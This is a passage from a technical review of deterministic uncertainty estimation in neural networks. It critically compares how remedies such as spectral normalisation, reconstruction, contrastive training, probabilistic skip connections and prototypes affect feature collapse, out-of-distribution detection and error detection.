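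The Gaussian-process layer adds little once the network has spectral normalisation. SNGP scored about one point higher than softmax entropy from a spectrally normalised network on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and no higher on SVHN. The comparison may understate the layer's benefit, because Mukhoti and colleagues scored SNGP by the entropy of its averaged predictions, which mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. They did not test SNGP's variance as a separate score.

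This mixing hurts active learning. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples chosen from the pool that contained sixty ambiguous digits for every clean one. SNGP and DUQ did significantly worse, although both constrain their features. With a pool of clean digits only, DDU needed 160 examples to reach 90% accuracy, and softmax entropy needed 245.

### CIFAR-100 as the training data

The pattern changes when the networks learn CIFAR-100 instead:

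| Spectral normalisation | Score | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Softmax entropy | 77.42% | 81.53% |
| No | Feature density | 87.54% | 78.13% |
| Yes | Softmax entropy | 85.37% | 82.57% |
| Yes | Gaussian process (SNGP) | 85.71% | 78.85% |
| Yes | Feature density | 87.53% | 83.13% |

On SVHN, spectral normalisation makes no difference to feature density, which beats softmax entropy by ten points without it. On Tiny-ImageNet, feature density does worse than softmax entropy until spectral normalisation adds five points, which is the best evidence in the ablation that the constraint matters.

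Some of those five points may instead come from a numerical fix that suits one network better than the other. CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for an invertible covariance matrix, so the density needs a fix such as adding a small constant to every variance. Spectral normalisation can change the scale of the features, which would make the same constant relatively larger or smaller.

Spectral normalisation also raised the AUROC of softmax entropy on SVHN by eight points, although softmax entropy doesn't measure distance from the training features. The constraint probably affects training in other ways, for example by limiting how large the class scores become. An improvement after adding spectral normalisation is therefore weak evidence that the network now preserves distances.

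The comparison may also measure more than the effect of spectral normalisation. The scores without it are identical to those of the plain softmax baseline wherever both appear, so they presumably come from the same networks. If those networks also lacked the average pooling and leaky ReLUs that Mukhoti and colleagues used to increase sensitivity, the ablation measures the combined effect of all three changes.

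### Are residual connections more important?

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity matters more than smoothness. They treat residual connections as the source of sensitivity and spectral normalisation as the source of smoothness. A Wide-ResNet without spectral normalisation did almost as well as one with it, whereas VGG-16, which has no residual connections, did much worse. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROCs were:

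| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Density with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 85.76% | 89.25% | 89.62% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 94.44% | 96.08% | 97.86% |

Spectral normalisation barely helped VGG-16 on SVHN, and the network's density scores on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet fell slightly. This fits the theory, because spectral normalisation gives no lower bound without residual connections.

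The gap between the two networks is much weaker evidence about residual connections, because the networks also differ in depth, width and number of features, and VGG-16 is the less accurate classifier (93.63% compared with 95.98%). The gap is also larger for softmax entropy (8.7 points) than for feature density (6.8 points). If VGG-16 did badly mainly because its features had collapsed, we would expect the larger gap in feature density, which depends directly on where the features lie.

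The results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 support their reading better. On SVHN, the two architectures were within a point of each other by softmax entropy but 12 points apart by feature density. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the gap was again larger for softmax entropy. Residual connections may well matter, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. Measuring their effect would require removing them from a Wide-ResNet and keeping everything else the same.

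DDU's results with DenseNet-121 suggest that the addition in a residual block isn't essential. A DenseNet keeps each layer's input by placing it alongside the output, so a layer computes (x, g(x)) instead of x + g(x). For two inputs,

‖(x, g(x)) − (x′, g(x′))‖² = ‖x − x′‖² + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²

The result is never smaller than ‖x − x′‖², whatever g is, so this step preserves a lower bound without any spectral normalisation. But the layers between a DenseNet's blocks reduce the number of channels and the resolution, so the whole network can still lose information. DDU reached an AUROC of 96.21% on SVHN with a DenseNet, higher than with a ResNet-50 or a ResNet-110.

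Toy experiments support spectral normalisation more strongly. Liu and colleagues trained a network with residual connections and a Gaussian-process output on Two Moons. Its predictions stayed confident away from the data unless it also had spectral normalisation, so residual connections alone were not enough to prevent the problem.

The Two Moons and image results may disagree because of the number of dimensions. Two Moons has two input values and the network has 128 features, so it can preserve every distance. An image classifier has far fewer features than pixels and must lose some information, with or without the constraint. A large benefit on Two Moons therefore doesn't imply a similar benefit on images.

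### The strength of the constraint

If a constraint improves uncertainty estimates, making it stronger should improve them further, up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training networks on MNIST with a range of constraint strengths and rotating the test digits by up to 180°. They measured how well each uncertainty score ranked wrong predictions above right ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. They also included MIR, which trains the features to retain enough information to reconstruct the input.

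| Method | Pearson correlation with ranking quality | Spearman correlation with ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The signs of the correlations for DDU and SNGP are ambiguous. Both methods use the spectral normalisation coefficient as the parameter, and a smaller coefficient means a stronger constraint. Postels and colleagues describe the values as correlations with regularisation strength, but they don't say whether they reversed the signs for these two methods. If they didn't, stronger normalisation went with better rankings for DDU and worse ones for SNGP. If they did, it was the other way round. Either way, the same constraint had opposite effects in the two methods.

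DUQ's result is clearer, because a larger penalty weight always means a stronger constraint. Stronger gradient penalties went with worse rankings. They chose the weight by validation loss, which is a poor guide here because it measures performance on familiar data, while the penalty is meant to help with unfamiliar data. The best value was zero for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the DUQ they compared with other methods had no constraint on its features. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 84.3%, close to the 86.1% that van Amersfoort and colleagues had reported for DUQ without the penalty.

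The experiment is a poor test of the bi-Lipschitz condition. Postels and colleagues describe the MNIST network as a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers and mention no residual connections, although they note elsewhere that spectral normalisation requires them. Without these connections, a smaller coefficient tightens only the upper bound and can make the features less sensitive. So the weak correlations for DDU and SNGP are little evidence for or against the theoretically recommended combination of spectral normalisation and residual connections.

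The measure also differs from OOD detection. Some errors on rotated digits have nothing to do with collapse, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 and a network should give it the features of a 9. Postels and colleagues also plotted OOD detection for the same networks, using images of clothing and of letters from many alphabets as the unfamiliar data, and again found no clear effect of constraint strength for DUQ, SNGP or DDU.

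### Training, architecture and prior

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) varied many more parts of the design, using DUE and the Natural Posterior Network (NatPN), a successor to Posterior Network that fits one flow density to the features of all classes together. Each result is an average over five runs with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Results in the table below are also averaged over five OOD datasets.

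| Change | Method | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flexible flow | NatPN | 51.0% | 72.9% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 | NatPN | 76.9% | 89.1% |
| Pre-training on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 | DUE | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 | NatPN | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 | DUE | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Best kernel instead of worst | DUE | 75.7% | 76.2% |

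The choice of density model made the largest difference. With a simple flow, NatPN's density was no better than chance at detecting OOD images, although its classification accuracy was within one percentage point of the other version's. A poor density model can therefore cause the same failure in OOD detection as feature collapse.

Pre-training also had a larger effect than any that Mukhoti and colleagues found for spectral normalisation, possibly because features learned from more varied images retain more of the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. But the pre-trained network had probably already seen pictures similar to those in STL-10, one of the five OOD datasets, because STL-10's images come from ImageNet. This overlap may explain part of the gain.

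The prior, meaning the model's default assumptions before it sees data, mattered little. Five kernels for DUE's Gaussian process gave nearly the same results on CIFAR-100 and on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Changing NatPN's prior produced no consistent improvement. Using different learning rates for the extractor and the uncertainty layer helped, and training the two together worked better on most measures than training the uncertainty layer on a fixed extractor.

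Charpentier and colleagues also tested the bi-Lipschitz constraint directly by comparing networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with residual connections plus a Lipschitz limit. The constraint reduced collapse on toy data, and they attribute most of this to the residual connections. Their result agrees with Mukhoti and colleagues' interpretation and is better evidence for it because it does not rely on comparing VGG-16 with a Wide-ResNet. OOD detection improved on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon.

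For CIFAR-100, this need not conflict with the earlier ablation, in which Mukhoti and colleagues found a gain on Tiny-ImageNet and none on SVHN. The five OOD datasets of Charpentier and colleagues include SVHN, a version of SVHN with unscaled pixel values, photographs of faces and tissue images, most of which look very different from CIFAR-100. The constraint may help mainly with OOD images that resemble the training data, and an average over such easy datasets would hide that benefit.

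The constrained networks were also less accurate on shifted data. For example, a network trained on grey digits should still recognise a coloured 7. If the constraint makes it represent colour, the features of the coloured digit move away from those of the grey ones, and the classifier may make more mistakes. But sensitivity to colour also helps the MNIST network flag coloured digits as unfamiliar, which it had to do because they were among the OOD inputs. A design can therefore improve on one measure simply by doing worse on the other. The right balance depends on whether the user wants the network to classify such inputs or reject them.

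### Training failures and failed replications

A constraint is useful only if the network trains reliably with it. Neither Mukhoti and colleagues nor Postels and colleagues could get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100, and Postels and colleagues also failed on semantic segmentation. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the problem to DUQ's loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With 100 classes, the loss for each image has one term that pulls it towards its class's centroid and 99 that push it away from the others.

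Postels and colleagues attribute the failures to DUQ's centroids, which become noisy when there are many classes with few images each. A batch of 128 images contains an average of 1.3 images of each CIFAR-100 class, compared with about 13 of each CIFAR-10 class, and any given CIFAR-100 class is missing from more than a quarter of batches. Both explanations concern DUQ's output layer, so the failures are not evidence against the gradient penalty. But they limit the published comparisons between DUQ and the spectrally normalised methods to datasets with few classes.

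Spectral normalisation is easier to train with, but Postels and colleagues found that it roughly doubled training time per image, from 1.14 milliseconds for a softmax network to 2.26 for DDU. Fitting a density to an existing classifier needs no retraining, so it makes sense to try that first and add the constraint only if it improves the results.

The differences between implementations are much larger than the effect of the constraint. When Postels and colleagues trained DDU on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, its AUROC on SVHN was 66.3%, over 30 points below the original result. Their network classified only 88.4% of the test images correctly, had just 100 features and used a coefficient of 7 instead of 3. They didn't test which of these differences was responsible.

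An earlier density method by Postels and colleagues reached 74% on the same pair of datasets with an unconstrained ResNet. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest feature collapse as one possible reason for the low score. But their own Wide-ResNet scored 96.08% without spectral normalisation, so the missing constraint cannot explain most of the gap.

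## Remedies that do not bound the Lipschitz constant

Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation limit how features change with the distance between images, but pixel distance is often a poor guide to how images differ in meaning. Other remedies try to make the features more informative. In their 2022 comparison of methods, Postels and colleagues call features informative if they retain more about the input than the labels require. This definition does not depend on how one measures the distance between inputs.

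The underlying principle comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, then

H(x) ≥ H(z₁) ≥ H(z₂) ≥ …

where H is entropy. Each layer computes its output from the previous one alone, so it can lose information about the input but never regain it. A remedy therefore has to prevent the loss during training or take the features from a layer before the loss. Entropy is also an average over familiar inputs. A network could keep everything about those and still map an unfamiliar input onto them.

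### Reconstructing the input

MIR, the method in the 2020 paper, adds a decoder D during training. The decoder is a second network that tries to rebuild the input from the features z. Both networks train on the loss

L = L_class + λ · MSE(x, D(z))

where MSE is the mean squared error over pixels. In the two-feature example, a decoder that gets no information about x₂ can do no better than guess its mean, so its average squared error on x₂ is 1. Features that include x₂ avoid this error. After training, MIR discards the decoder and fits a density to the features, so a prediction still takes one pass.

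Good reconstruction implies a lower bound on the distance between features. Suppose that the decoder stretches distances by a factor of at most M, and that its reconstructions of x and x′ miss by distances e and e′. By the triangle inequality,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − e − e′) / M

If two images are 10 apart, both errors are 2 and M is 5, the features must be at least 1.2 apart. But training reduces the errors only on training images and does not limit M. An OOD image can have an error as large as its distance from a familiar image, which makes the bound zero.

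Strict collapse is still possible with MIR, but the decoder's reconstruction error could reveal it. If an OOD image has the same features as a familiar one, the decoder returns the familiar image for both, so its error on the OOD image is large. MIR's density score does not use this error, and checking it would require keeping the decoder and running it on every new input.

MIR also depends on an input distance, because its reconstruction loss is the mean squared error, which measures distance in pixel space. The loss therefore penalises a decoder more for missing a one-pixel shift of the digit 1 than for missing the bar that turns it into a 7.

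Postels and colleagues tested MIR with a fully connected network trained on MNIST, using Fashion-MNIST as the OOD data, and a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, using STL-10 (object photographs). In both cases, the AUROC rose with λ, even at values too small to reduce accuracy noticeably. When they gradually rotated the digits or added noise to the house numbers, networks with different λ were about equally accurate but flagged very different shares of the altered images. This makes λ hard to choose, because accuracy doesn't indicate which value gives the right amount of uncertainty.

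They also found that using an earlier layer of an ordinary network could improve OOD detection by a similar amount, with no change to training. These are the AUROCs for densities fitted to different layers of a ResNet-18:

| Familiar data | OOD data | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 97.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 97.6% |
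| SVHN | SVHN rotated by 90° | 61.5% | 64.6% | 68.9% | 91.8% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 4.2% | 2.9% | 9.1% | 73.6% | 72.3% |

In the last row, the features at layer 9 separate the two datasets almost perfectly, since reversing a score with an AUROC of 2.9% gives one with 97.1%. But the house numbers have the higher density, as Nalisnick and colleagues found for densities over pixels. Informative features are therefore not enough for OOD detection if the density is higher for OOD inputs.

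The second row has a different explanation. Postels and colleagues argue that early convolutional layers represent local details, so they are unlikely to capture a change to the whole image, such as a rotation.

### Contrastive training

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a matching task instead of a decoder. Their method builds on SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. A small additional network turns the features of each copy into a vector u. If u′ is the vector of the other copy of the same image, the loss is

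−log [ exp(s(u, u′)/τ) / Σ_v exp(s(u, v)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The loss is small if u is much more similar to u′ than to the copies of other images. The network learns to classify the images at the same time.

The matching task works against neural collapse. Suppose a batch contains 100 images of each class and all images of a class have identical features. Then u is equally similar to 199 other copies, so the loss is at least log 199 ≈ 5.3. The loss can fall below this value only if the features distinguish images of the same class.

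Winkens and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points that differ only in x₁. A network trained on the labels alone gave a density with an AUROC of 67%, and contrastive training raised it to 100%. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 and treated each class of CIFAR-100 in turn as OOD, using the Mahalanobis distance as the score. Contrastive training helped most with classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10, such as leopards, which look like cats and dogs. This is plausible because a classifier can recognise cats without the features that distinguish them from leopards.

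The alterations replace the input distance, since they determine which differences the network learns to ignore. If they include small shifts, the network treats the shifted 1 as the same image and the 7 as a different one. This grouping matches meaning better than pixel distance does.

But the network may also ignore differences that should mark an input as unfamiliar. Winkens and colleagues want features that are sensitive to lighting and other properties of the imaging process, yet their alterations include changes in brightness and contrast. An overexposed photograph from a faulty camera could therefore get nearly the same features as a normal one. Postels and colleagues add that the alterations have to suit the task.

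Contrastive training also needs large batches, which is why Postels and colleagues did not try it on semantic segmentation. On CIFAR-10, their contrastive network classified 94.5% of test images correctly, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary one. They attribute the higher accuracy to long pre-training and extensive alterations. Better OOD detection after contrastive training may therefore come partly from a better classifier, not only from less collapse.

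They also count Posterior Network as a method with informative features. Its loss rewards Dirichlet distributions with high entropy, and so favours low densities at the training features. Because a density must integrate to one, this spreads the features over a larger volume. But rescaling the features has the same effect without adding information. The method also needed a feature space of at most about ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100 it classified 52.0% of test images correctly, compared with 61.0% for an ordinary softmax network.

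### Invertible networks

An invertible network loses no information before its output layer, so strict collapse is impossible. Postels and colleagues left such networks out of their experiments because every layer must have as many outputs as inputs and training is often unstable.

Invertibility does not prevent approximate collapse, because an invertible map can bring distinct inputs arbitrarily close together. In the two-feature example, the extractor (x₁, tanh x₂) is invertible because tanh is always increasing, but it squeezes all large values of x₂ into a tiny interval just below 1.

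| Input | Features |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 0.995) |
| (1, 1000) | (1, 1.000) |

The features of the OOD input (1, 1000) are only 0.005 away from those of (1, 3). The second feature has a standard deviation of about 0.63 over the training data, so a value of 1 is 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, and a Gaussian fitted to the features would accept the input. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for a feature that is uniformly too small, such as 0.001x₂, but not for the way tanh squeezes large values together. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh returns exactly 1 for every value above about 10, so the collapse becomes strict in practice.

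One can correct for the squeezing by adding the logarithm of the volume change, log |det ∂z/∂x|, to the log-density of the features. At (1, 1000), this lowers the log-density by about 2,000, which flags the input as unusual. But the corrected score estimates the density of the input itself, which for images is a density over pixels, so the problem that Nalisnick and colleagues found returns.

### Probabilistic skip connections

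Jimenez and Katzfuss leave the trained network as it is and look for an earlier layer whose features have not yet collapsed. They choose it with two measures. One is the variance ratio from the discussion of neural collapse, which serves as a proxy for sensitivity. The other, a proxy for smoothness, is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. The procedure has four steps:

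1. Compute both measures for every layer, using training images for the variance ratio and held-out images for the accuracy.
2. Among the layers with a variance ratio above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If its ratio is very close to 0.2, use the layers on both sides of the cutoff.
3. Project the layer's output onto fewer dimensions with a Tucker decomposition, which reduces the number of channels and the number of image positions separately. Choose the smallest sizes that don't change either measure dramatically.
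4. Fit one Gaussian per class to the projected features to detect OOD inputs, and a linear classifier with a Laplace approximation to predict the classes.

The result is called a probabilistic skip connection because the new density and classifier bypass the remaining layers. The accuracy condition is important because very early layers can give the reversed scores seen in the ResNet-18 table, even though they always have at least as much information about the input as later layers.

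Jimenez and Katzfuss compared two ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, one with spectral normalisation and one without. The variance ratio stayed above 0.2 until the final layer in the normalised network but fell below 0.2 earlier in the ordinary one. Some of the ordinary network's layers before that drop were already about as accurate as its last layer. In variance ratio and accuracy, these layers resemble the last feature layer of the normalised network.

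They then repeated DDU's Dirty-MNIST test. The first AUROC column shows how well feature density separated digits from clothing, and the second shows how well the entropy of the predictions separated clean from ambiguous digits.

| Network | Digits or clothing | Clean or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 97% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 99% | 84% |
| ResNet-18 with skip connection | 99% | 93% |
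| VGG-16 | 93% | 98% |
| VGG-16 with skip connection | 100% | 95% |

The ResNet-18 results provide little evidence about collapse, because the ordinary network already reached 99%. The VGG-16 results are better evidence, because the skip connection removed nearly all the errors without retraining, even though the network has no residual connections. The earlier features must therefore have contained information that distinguishes clothing from digits. Part of the gain may still come from a better-fitting density, since the method reduces the number of features as well as changing the layer. In both architectures, the skip connection made ambiguous digits slightly harder to recognise.

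On CIFAR-10, they compared class predictions from a Wide-ResNet-28-10 over ten runs:

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 2.3 points |
| With spectral normalisation | 96.0% | 2.2 points |
| With skip connection | 95.8% | 0.5 points |

The improvement in calibration is clear, but it probably comes from the new classifier rather than from avoiding feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues got most of this improvement on a similar network with temperature scaling alone.

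The method's main weakness is that the variance ratio doesn't measure how much information a layer retains. The projection in step 3 can only discard information, yet it raised the ratio from 0.28 to 0.50 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.26 to 0.36 for VGG-16. This can happen if the projection removes directions in which the classes differ strongly. A layer can also pass the test despite harmful collapse, as the extractor that keeps only x₁ does.

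### Prototypes instead of a constraint

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, claim that their method, DDAR, overcomes feature collapse while relaxing the Lipschitz constraint. DDAR inserts a layer between the extractor and DUQ's output layer. The new layer has m prototypes p₁, …, p_m, which are vectors that the network learns during training. It replaces the features z with m numbers:

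exp(−cos(z, p_i)), for i = 1, …, m

The cosine comparison is called a distinction maximisation layer. Two additional loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes different and to make each input's features depend on several of them. The printed formula for the first term has the wrong sign, since minimising it would make the prototypes more similar.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant promotes collapse. They rely on a theorem that the values of a function of Gaussian inputs concentrate more tightly around their mean as the function's Lipschitz constant shrinks. But scaling up a function raises its constant without separating inputs that had the same value, so the theorem does not show that allowing a larger constant restores lost information.

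They also state that the new features are "distance preserving", but the accompanying proposition gives only an upper bound on how far the features can move, which does not rule out collapse. The proposition also concerns distances between extractor outputs, not between inputs, and if the extractor gives two inputs the same z, the prototypes cannot separate them.

The prototype layer causes some strict collapse of its own, because a cosine discards the length of z, just as feature normalisation does. Suppose the extractor passes x₁ and x₂ through unchanged. The OOD input (1, 1000) then has the same direction as the ordinary input (0.001, 1), so the prototype layer makes them identical even though the extractor keeps them far apart.

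The experiments provide one direct look at collapse. On Two Moons, an ordinary network placed both classes and the OOD points on a single line in a two-dimensional projection of its features, while DDAR kept them apart. The image results are AUROCs with SVHN as the OOD data:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 92.8% | 76.3% |
| MIR | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| DUQ | 93.9% | 77.7% |
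| SNGP | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| DDU | 93.6% | 82.6% |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | 94.9% | 82.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 94.7% | 83.2% |

DDAR's lead over DDU on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, DDU's score is more than four points below the score Mukhoti and colleagues originally reported. MIR did worse than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10, which weakens the case for reconstruction. It is unclear which network produced these results. Zhang and colleagues say they used the 12-layer feed-forward network from Two Moons, with 128 units per layer, but such a network would not normally come close to their accuracies of about 95% on CIFAR-10.

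The DDAR ablation on CIFAR-100 varies only the two additional loss terms. The AUROC was 81.3% or 82.2% with one term and 82.9% with both. Every version includes the prototypes, so the ablation doesn't measure their contribution. Comparing DDAR with DUQ, which has no prototypes, doesn't isolate their effect either, because DUQ also uses a gradient penalty. The claim that DDAR works with any architecture still needs a test on a network without residual connections, because the network in the paper has them.

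The results support the weaker claim that a network can do about as well as SNGP and DDU on this benchmark without a Lipschitz constraint. The DDU ablation had already suggested this.

### Pre-training on more varied data

Pre-training is a less direct remedy. A network that has learned to distinguish a thousand kinds of object needs features for many differences that don't matter in a ten-class task, so fewer unfamiliar inputs should collapse. Charpentier and colleagues found large gains from ImageNet pre-training, which is consistent with this.

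Further training can undo the benefit of pre-training, as it did when Yang, Kar and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on a single domain. Freezing the pre-trained features would preserve the benefit, but Charpentier and colleagues mostly got better results by training the extractor together with the uncertainty layer. One could also keep a frozen copy of the pre-trained network for OOD detection and train another copy for the task, but this would require two forward passes.

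Pre-trained features still need a suitable score, as Müller and Hein showed by normalising the features of ImageNet networks. Zhang and colleagues report a similar dependence for BERT, a pre-trained language model, which they trained to sort users' requests into 150 services. Softmax entropy detected requests outside these services with an AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 91.7% for DUQ, 96.4% for an ensemble, and 96.9% for both SNGP and DDAR. All of these methods started from BERT, so the differences come from what each method added to it.

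Pre-training is not guaranteed to prevent feature collapse, because the pre-training data determine which differences the features represent. Features learned from everyday photographs may not capture the effects of a subtle fault in a medical scanner.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main assumption | Retraining | Collapse that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIR | Details that help to rebuild familiar images also reveal OOD inputs | Yes, with a decoder | OOD inputs that the decoder reconstructs badly |
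| Contrastive training | The chosen alterations never make an input unfamiliar | Yes, with large batches | Inputs that differ from familiar ones only by such alterations |
| Invertible network | Features stay far enough apart for the density model | Yes, with a special architecture | Approximate collapse |
| Probabilistic skip connection | The two measures identify a layer that is sensitive to OOD inputs | No | Collapse before the chosen layer or in the projection |
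| DDAR | The direction of the features contains what matters | Yes | Collapse in the extractor, and features that differ only in length |
| Pre-training | The earlier task required the differences that matter now | Not if the features stay fixed | Differences that the earlier task ignored |

With a trained classifier, the easiest remedy to try is using features from an earlier layer. If no layer separates a sample of realistic OOD inputs from familiar ones under any density model, it is worth retraining with a remedy that changes the features.

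## Detecting unfamiliar inputs versus detecting errors

Most of the experiments so far judge an uncertainty score by how well it separates OOD inputs from familiar ones. But users of a classifier often want something else, such as a warning that a particular prediction is wrong. A score can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

### Four different tasks

An uncertainty estimate can serve at least four purposes:

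1. OOD detection ranks inputs from a different distribution above familiar ones.
2. Error detection ranks wrong predictions above right ones.
3. Calibration requires the class probabilities to match how often the predictions are right.
4. Active learning selects the examples whose labels would improve the model most.

Whether an input is OOD depends only on where it came from, so the answer is the same for every network. Whether a prediction is wrong also depends on the network. For a classifier that has learned grey handwritten digits, the tasks come apart like this:

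| Input | OOD? | Prediction wrong? | Worth labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey 7, classified as a 7 | No | No | No |
| Coloured 7, classified as a 7 | Yes | No | Only if colour confuses the network elsewhere |
| Ambiguous 4, classified as a 9 | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Shoe | Yes | Yes | No |

A low density for the coloured 7 is correct in OOD detection but a false alarm in error detection. A high density for the ambiguous 4 is also correct in OOD detection, but it misses the error.

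Calibration is different because it concerns the values of the probabilities, not their order. Suppose a network is 60% confident in every right prediction and 59% confident in every wrong one. Its confidence perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones, but if 95% of the predictions are right, the calibration error is about 35 points. A network that is 90% confident in every prediction and right 90% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for finding mistakes.

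We can calculate how far OOD detection and error detection overlap. Suppose that half the test inputs are familiar, with an error rate of e₀, and half are unfamiliar, with an error rate of e₁. Take a score that separates the two halves perfectly but ranks inputs at random within each half. Its AUROC for error detection is

½ + ½ [ e₁ / (e₀ + e₁) − (1 − e₁) / (2 − e₀ − e₁) ]

The first fraction is the share of wrong predictions that fall on unfamiliar inputs, and the second is the same share for right predictions. Conversely, a score that separates errors perfectly has an AUROC of ½ + ½(e₁ − e₀) for OOD detection. With an error rate of 4% on familiar inputs, this gives:

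| Error rate on unfamiliar inputs | Perfect OOD detector, used to find errors | Perfect error detector, used to find OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 73% | 63% |
| 100% | 98% | 98% |

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is almost the same task as detecting errors when the unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the known classes, because every prediction on them is wrong. The tasks differ most for inputs such as mildly corrupted photographs, which still belong to a known class and are often classified correctly.

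### Corrupted images and simulated driving

Postels and colleagues tested error detection under gradually increasing shifts. They call this "calibration" but report the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, because most deterministic methods don't output probabilities whose calibration one could measure in the usual way.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which add 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained semantic segmentation networks, some on real street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and others on midday scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. They tested the Cityscapes networks on corrupted versions of the street scenes, and the CARLA networks on scenes with the sun progressively lowered to below the horizon or with increasingly heavy rain.

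| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| MIR | 79.0% | 72.6% | 72.9% | 74.4% |
| DDU | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and compares the outputs, so it isn't a single-pass method. DDU had the lowest AUROC on three of the four tests and was within 0.2 points of the lowest on the other. On the driving scenes its AUROC was below chance, so wrongly labelled pixels tended to have slightly higher density than correctly labelled ones. This may be because a dark sky or a wet road looks very different from the training scenes but is still easy to label.

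Even the 67.3% on CIFAR-10-C may overstate how well density detects errors. The figure pools all severity levels, including clean images. A score that measured only corruption strength would beat 50% on this mixture, because stronger corruption causes more errors.

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only deterministic method that consistently beats softmax entropy. That holds for three of the four tests, but SNGP was 0.1 points behind softmax entropy on the driving scenes.

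### What density leaves out

They attribute this to density ignoring the predictive distribution, whereas SNGP derives its uncertainty from that distribution. They accept that an input's position in feature space carries some information about whether the prediction is right, but the features also contain a lot of irrelevant information.

In the softmax formula, the class probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. If we add a vector v to the features z and w_c · v is the same for every class c, the probabilities do not change. With 100 features and ten classes, as in the CIFAR-10 network for DDU, at least 91 independent directions have this property. Moving an input's features far along one of them can make their density arbitrarily low without changing the prediction. If corruption moves images mainly in such directions, density detects the corruption but is only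 weakly related to the errors.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Like DDU, MIR fits one Gaussian per class to the features and ignores the predictive distribution, yet on CIFAR-10-C it matched softmax entropy and scored almost 12 points higher than DDU. The DDU network in these experiments was also poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which density is supposed to do well, with an AUROC of only 66.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. So part of DDU's low score probably comes from this particular implementation.

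A more basic reply is also available: Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU to measure unfamiliarity with density and ambiguity with softmax entropy, so a test that ranks predictions by density alone leaves out half of the method. In the earlier example, the classifier is wrong half the time at the point halfway between the two Gaussian classes. DDU accepts this point as familiar but marks the prediction as doubtful because its entropy is high.

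The reply works for familiar inputs. For shifted ones, DDU's rule is to distrust all predictions on low-density inputs, including the correct ones, so the false alarms remain. An error detector also needs to rank inputs, and the rule only sorts them into groups. Producing a ranking requires combining the two scores. Postels and colleagues mention DEUP, which does this by learning to predict the model's error from a normalising flow's log-density and an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

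Mukhoti and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C, but for OOD detection, with every corrupted image counted as a positive case. DDU did better than the other single-pass methods. If a slightly blurred ship gets a low density but the network still recognises it, that is a success in their test and a failure in the error-detection test. This difference partly explains the opposite results for DDU on the same images.

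### Choosing data to label

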